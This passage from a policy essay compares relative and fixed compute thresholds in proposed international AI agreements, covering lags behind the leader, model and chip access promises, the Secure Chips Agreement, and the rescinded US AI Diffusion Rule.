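A compute ratio is easier for a finance minister to understand as a lag in time. A leader whose compute grows fivefold a year takes log 10 ÷ log 5 years, or about 17 months, to grow tenfold. A restrained state at the relative threshold, a tenth of the leader's compute, therefore trains runs as large as the leader's were 17 months earlier, and this lag stays constant as long as the leader keeps its pace. A state at the fixed threshold also starts 17 months behind, but it falls another year behind each year, so after three years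 it is about 4.4 years behind.

These lags compare the size of training runs. The lags in ability are the same only if the restrained state's methods are as far behind the leader's as its compute is, which might be true of a state cut off from the leader's research. If everyone has the same methods, and those methods triple in efficiency each year, the lags in ability are shorter.

| Years after signature | Leader's run ÷ fixed threshold | Lag with old methods | Lag with the leader's methods |
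|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 50 | 29 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 250 | 41 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 1,250 | 53 months | 32 months |

Under the relative threshold, the first row applies every year. The difference between the two lag columns shows roughly how much a state gains from access to the leader's methods. Under the relative threshold, that access shortens the state's lag by about seven months, whatever the year. Under the fixed threshold, it shortens the lag by seven months at signature and 21 months after three years. A state that accepts a fixed threshold should therefore place a high value on scientific exchange and be wary of any clause that restricts it, such as the ban on research in the MIRI draft.

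#### Growth without parity

The relative threshold lets a restrained state grow as fast as the leader but never catch up, however hard it works or however much it spends. Its companies can train a larger model every year, and its researchers stay close enough to the frontier to follow developments there. But the state has less control over its own future, because its limit rises more slowly if the leader slows down.

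Under a fixed threshold, a restrained state knows exactly what it is agreeing to when it signs. It gives up little at first, but more each year that the leader keeps advancing.

Whether that rising cost matters depends on what a state wants AI for. Some uses are valuable regardless of what anyone else has. A hospital that reads scans with a permitted model is better off each year as methods improve, even though it loses something by not having the newest model.

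Other uses are competitive. A software company in a restrained state competes with companies using models trained with 1,250 times as much compute, and a defence ministry has to protect its networks against whatever models a hostile government can run. For both, a model that improves slowly may be worth less each year. I expect governments to give this loss more weight than the hospital's gain, because exporters and generals are better organised than patients.

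Most states will never reach either limit. On the MIRI team's assumptions, about 1,000 H100s, which cost around $31 million in 2025, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in four months. After three years the relative threshold would be 125 times as high. A run at that threshold would take 125,000 H100s over the same four months, costing about $3.9 billion at 2025 prices. Newer chips would reduce the bill, but a rising limit would still mainly benefit rich states. The choice of definition matters less to poorer states than what they receive in return for accepting a limit.

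### When the leader stops too

An agreement can also limit the leader, in a provision analogous to Article VI. If the leader stays at 10²⁶ FLOP, the ratio stays at ten under both definitions. After three years, a restrained state at the fixed threshold faces a gap 125 times smaller than it would with an exempt leader. The leader's restraint probably helps that state more than any package of chips and model access would, and it does not need renewing as technology changes, as a package does.

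The leader's limit needs checking. Restrained states would rely on it just as the leader relies on theirs, so they could reasonably ask for inspectors in the leader's data centres.

A halt is also easy to reverse. Suppose the leader stops for three years but keeps buying chips at its old rate, perhaps to run the models it already has. If it then leaves the agreement, it could train a model with 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP within months, widening the gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,250. Restrained states that had planned around a stable gap would have little time to respond. They would want a limit on the leader's stock of training-capable hardware as well as on its training runs, or at least a long notice period for withdrawal.

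Even a halt leaves a tenfold difference in what the parties may do. The MIRI draft avoids this, at least on paper, by setting a single ceiling for all parties. A government would find "the same limit as the Americans" much easier to defend at home than "a tenth of it".

### Promises that go out of date

Help for restrained states needs a definition just as frontier AI does, and the same two kinds are available.

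> *Illustration, named model:* The exempt Party shall give each restrained State access for civilian purposes to the model listed in the Annex.

> *Illustration, moving access:* The exempt Party shall give each restrained State access for civilian purposes to every general-purpose model within six months after its developer first uses it.

If the annex lists the leader's best model at signature and methods are shared, a restrained state could train an equally good model after ten months under the relative threshold, or 25 months under the fixed one. After that, the promised access saves the state the cost of training but gives it no ability it could not have built itself.

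| Promise | Under a relative threshold | Under a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's best model at signature | Adds nothing after 10 months | Adds nothing after 25 months |
| Each new model, after six months | Always 4 months ahead of what the state may build | 4 months ahead at signature, 26 after three years |
| Each new model, after twelve months | Never adds anything | Adds nothing for 3 months, then 20 months ahead after three years |

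The right delay therefore depends on the definition. Even a delay of only twelve months would make the promise worthless under a relative threshold of one tenth. Under a fixed threshold, a promise with the same delay would become more valuable every year and could make up for much of the restrained states' growing disadvantage.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months in general ability, so a state allowed to download them gains little from getting access to closed models six months late. Exempt leaders would have to offer access sooner, or offer something the open models lack. Cyber defence is an obvious candidate because open models have trailed by longer there, but it is also where leaders are most reluctant to share, since a model that finds security holes helps attackers too. If a treaty promised access to "GPT-6 Astra" without specifying the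 version, restrained states might get one that refuses cyber defence work.

The starting date of the six months also matters. If the period began at public release, a leader could keep its best models unreleased and owe the restrained states nothing. Counting from the developer's first use would prevent this, but someone would have to know when that was.

"Access" could mean receiving a model's weights or using the model through an application programming interface (API), which connects users to a model running on the developer's machines. Handing over the weights would give a restrained state the very thing it has promised not to acquire. API access avoids this contradiction but keeps the state dependent, because the leader can close the connection within hours. A state that buys a nuclear reactor at least keeps it after a dispute with the supplier, although it still has to find fuel.

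Fixed funding commitments can go out of date in the same way. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, lead organiser of France's 2025 AI summit, wanted a €500 million fund for public interest AI and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The €500 million is a fixed amount, and would have bought fewer than 20,000 H100s at 2025 prices. If the one per cent were a share of the industry's investment, it would grow with the industry, and recipients would not have to negotiate a new figure every few years.

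### Chips as the reward

The Secure Chips Agreement would let states import large quantities of "state-of-the-art" AI chips if they committed to safe and secure practices and complied with them. These practices would include regulating AI in line with international safeguards and tracking advanced chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop the safeguards and help monitor compliance. Participating exporters would withhold the chips from other states until they complied.

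Belfield explains that a relative term like "state-of-the-art" suits the agreement's purpose because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile is out of date within a few years, or even months. A state that took its chips and then abandoned its safeguards would soon fall behind, so the exporters would always have something left to withhold. If the agreement named a particular chip instead, its hold over the members and its value to them would both weaken with every new generation.

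The proposal gives no numerical definition of the term, though it estimates that such chips make up less than one per cent of high-end chips. This leaves the exporters much discretion. They could sell members last year's product and call it state-of-the-art, or decide that this year's is too sensitive for anyone outside a small circle. A restrained state would want something closer to the moving-access clause above, such as a right to buy any AI chip within a set number of months of its first sale.

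How useful chips are to a restrained state depends on its training limit. Under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a state can use about 1,000 H100s for training and would need more only to run models or do experiments. Those extra chips may still be valuable, since a country has to run models to get any use out of them. Under a relative threshold, the state needs ever more chips to train up to its limit, so a right to train would be of little use without a right to buy chips.

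On paper, the Secure Chips Agreement restrains no state permanently. Any government that meets the safeguards may buy large quantities of chips, and one that falls short can try again. Members mostly give up the freedom to build without oversight. This makes it a fairer bargain than the NPT, under which a non-nuclear state can never gain nuclear-weapon status, whatever its conduct.

Belfield still expects critics to say that the agreement unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not, as they say of the NPT. He thinks that large importers without effective regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent it. He answers that chip export controls already exist and will continue, so the agreement at least adds a path to loosening them. That answer is reasonable for a state already subject to the controls, but poor for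 one that can buy chips freely today and would have to accept inspections to keep doing so.

Belfield's reasons for a restrained state to join mainly concern what happens in other countries. A government that regulates its own AI companies would not want a neighbour to become a "compute haven", like a tax haven, where developers went to escape the rules. It would also fear an accident abroad. These motives seem strong enough only for states that already worry about frontier AI. The rest would have to be induced by access to chips, which works only while no supplier outside the agreement sells good enough ones. Belfield judges that an independent supply chain is years if not decades away, but concedes that the controls encourage rivals to build one.

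He also lists possible features on the chips themselves, including location checks and remote enforcement. These would make cheating harder and would let exporters monitor or restrict hardware that a state had already bought. If exporters could switch those chips off remotely, which Finke's proposal assumes they cannot, the restrained states' reward would be much less secure.

### The American offer of January 2025

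Governments have come close to making such an offer once, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, contains the full rule. The rule was American law and no other country had agreed to it, but it sorted countries into groups, set what each could have, and offered more to governments that gave assurances.

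The favoured group contained the United States and eighteen others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies could generally get the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under an American arms embargo remained under the old restrictions. Everyone else fell in the middle. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that this middle group included NATO and EU members, Israel and Singapore alongside countries that American officials suspect of passing chips on. In the US government's view, none of the middle countries had adopted similar controls on advanced chips.

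The restrained states in this scheme are the middle group. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the policy would let them develop "any AI models short of the frontier", which describes what they give up in relative terms. The rule expressed this limit in numbers in several ways, some fixed and some changing over time.

| Provision for the middle group | Amount | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
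| Ordinary licences, per country | About 50,000 H100s in total for 2025 to 2027 | Fixed, or doubled in return for government assurances |
| Approved national company, per country | About 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Follows a published schedule |
| Approved company from the favoured group | Up to 7% of its computing power in any one country | Grows with the company |
| Weights of closed models | Controlled from 10²⁶ FLOP | Rises with the best open-weight model |
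| Use of models through an API | No new limit | None |

The official text measures chips by "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The H100 figures in the table are based on about 15,800 units per chip.

The country allocation is a rather crude absolute definition. It gave every country the same 790 million units, so India and Iceland had equal shares. It would have allowed quite a lot at the start. On the MIRI team's assumptions, the full allocation of about 50,000 H100s would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three weeks if all the chips worked on a single model, although no country would give its entire supply to one training run. But the total had to last three years. In 2027, one approved company could have held more than six times the ordinary allocation in a single country.

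The schedule for approved companies came from a relative standard. Officials estimated the size of the clusters (groups of linked chips) that the leading developers would need, and set each quarter's allocation about twelve months, or one generation, behind. They published three years of allocations in advance so that companies could plan. The allocation tripled during 2025 and then rose a little under threefold by the start of 2027. It stayed flat for the rest of that year, so if the leaders had kept growing, the one-year lag would have been closer to two years by December.

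A restrained state would have known its limits for only three years, much less than the life of a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to set later allocations because security needs and the industry were changing, and said it would review the allocations annually.

#### The 25 and 7 per cent limits

The limits on where companies could build were relative too. An approved company from the favoured group could place no more than 25 per cent of its computing power in countries outside that group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States, which limited what they could build even in favoured countries such as France and Japan.

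A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 70,000 in Brazil, for example, and 250,000 across the whole middle group. If the company tripled in size, Brazil's maximum would rise to 210,000 without any new negotiation, which is what a restrained state should want from a benefit clause. But 7 per cent was only a ceiling, and the company could choose to put nothing in Brazil.

The host state would also not have controlled the chips on its soil. Under the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved companies needed permission to train a controlled model in the middle group's territory. They could fine-tune one there using up to a quarter of the original training compute, run models, and sell access to them. Brazil would have gained faster service and some construction work, but its own developers would have gained little beyond what they could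 already get by renting machines abroad.

To gain approval, a company from a middle-group country had to be free of ties to Chinese military and intelligence bodies, remove its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and network equipment, and report its chips to Washington twice a year. Its government also needed an arrangement with the United States, and the company could lose its status if either side ended that arrangement. Gibson Dunn expected these terms to push middle-group countries to align technologically with the United States over time.

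#### How the 10²⁶ figure was to move

The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and officials would by default refuse licences for the middle group. Anyone could still export published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that controlling models below that threshold would be useless because they were already stored around the world.

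The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold could rise as open-weight models improved. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), closed models weaker than the best open-weight model are not controlled, even if their training passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A thief would have no reason to steal one of these models when a better one could be downloaded.

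The regulation's own wording is different. Note 2 to the control exempts a model trained with fewer operations than the number "needed" to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, judged on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold is the larger of 10²⁶ and that number, which depends on whose methods one assumes. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is the number "needed", the threshold stays at 10²⁶ however good open models become, as long as their developers remain efficient. A closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then stay under control even if it were worse than Kimi K2.5.

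Under the other reading, the test is how much compute the closed model's own developer would have needed to match the open one. A developer with inefficient methods would have needed more than 1.2 × 10²⁶, so its weaker model would be exempt, as the press release intended. Exporters could rely on guidance from the Bureau, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, either of which would probably have settled the matter in favour of the second reading. A treaty that copied Note 2 would need to specify a reading in its text, because its parties would have no common regulator to ask.

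Either way, the adjustment did little for the restrained states, because the closed models it let them import were no better than those they could already download. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the adjustment was meant to reduce the cost to developers of closed models, and those developers did stand to gain.

A separate provision would have given the United States partial control over frontier models that restrained states trained themselves. American export law would have covered the weights of any closed model above the threshold that a developer abroad trained on advanced chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that the Bureau could enforce it.

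### "Second-tier status"

The grouping of countries caused the most offence. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and the European Commission objected as soon as the rule came out. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, also publicly opposed the rule. A country in the middle group might never have used its full allocation, but it could see from the list what Washington thought of it and which of its neighbours ranked higher.

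The Trump administration used the same argument to justify withdrawing the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce it. The Bureau claimed that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Adjusting the percentages would not have answered that complaint. A relative definition may be especially exposed to it, because it explicitly requires restrained states to stay behind someone else, which a single ceiling does not.

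The guidance that replaced the rule was narrower. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents released with the announcement, on chips used to train AI models, on preventing the diversion of chips, and on China's own advanced chips. They described what exporters should avoid and gave the middle group no allocation. The Bureau also promised a replacement rule, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes that it didn't say when the rule would come or what it would contain. In July 2026, the Federal Register entry for the original rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still pointed to a rescinding rule on the government's regulatory agenda.

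In practice, Washington turned to deals with individual countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both governments had the money and diplomatic influence to negotiate for themselves, which most of the middle group lack. The amount they accepted is measured in a named chip, so it will be worth less when the next generation of chips arrives.
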